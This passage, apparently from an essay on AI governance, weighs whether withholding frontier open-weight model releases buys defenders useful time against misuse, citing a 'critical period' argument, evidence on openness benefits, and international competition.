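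The further a model is ahead of the best free one, the more its release matters. If a leading company published its best model, a militant group would gain several months of progress at once, whereas it would gain almost nothing new from a model no better than the best free one.

### What a few months are worth

Supporters of withholding model weights have to show that someone would use the delay. Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious users. In that time, governments could restrict laboratory equipment or screen orders for synthetic DNA, and leading companies could build defenses with their better models.

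Six months may well be enough to fix the most serious software flaws. New laws take longer, and the American proposal for identity checks on cloud customers was still not in force after 14 months.

But if companies withhold every leading model, attackers stay several months behind, and defenders have better tools for as long as that lag lasts. The value of this lead depends on whether the tools help defenders. Pilz and colleagues warn that a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a somewhat weaker one.

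Supporters of openness have to show what the public gains from a particular release that it wouldn't get from paid access or from the next free model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, looked for evidence of such benefits and found few studies of open-weight models. They relied instead on research into related subjects, such as an estimate that open science adds €65 billion to €95 billion a year to the European Union's economy. Open weights probably have large benefits, since researchers can study the models closely and small firms can adapt them. But nobody seems to have measured how much of those benefits would be lost if each model were released half a year later.

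The short lag also weakens the case for publishing at once. If an equivalent free model will arrive in four months, militants lose little when a company withholds its own, but so do legitimate users. Supporters of openness can't treat the delay as trivial for terrorists and harmful for everyone else without explaining the difference. One possible explanation is national competition. Most of the leading open-weight models in Epoch AI's data are Chinese, so if an American company withholds its model, the main effect may be that people download a Chinese one instead. That is a serious argument for publishing, but it doesn't depend on whether terrorists can train their own models.

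A company that withholds a model's weights can still publish them later, but it cannot recall them once they are out. Özcan and colleagues therefore propose deciding case by case, with broader release for models whose developers have shown them to be safe. They recognize that without common standards, one company may withhold a model as too dangerous while another releases a similar one after hardly any testing. Their approach makes most sense for a company whose model is well ahead of the best free one, because waiting would keep that model from a group that could not build it.
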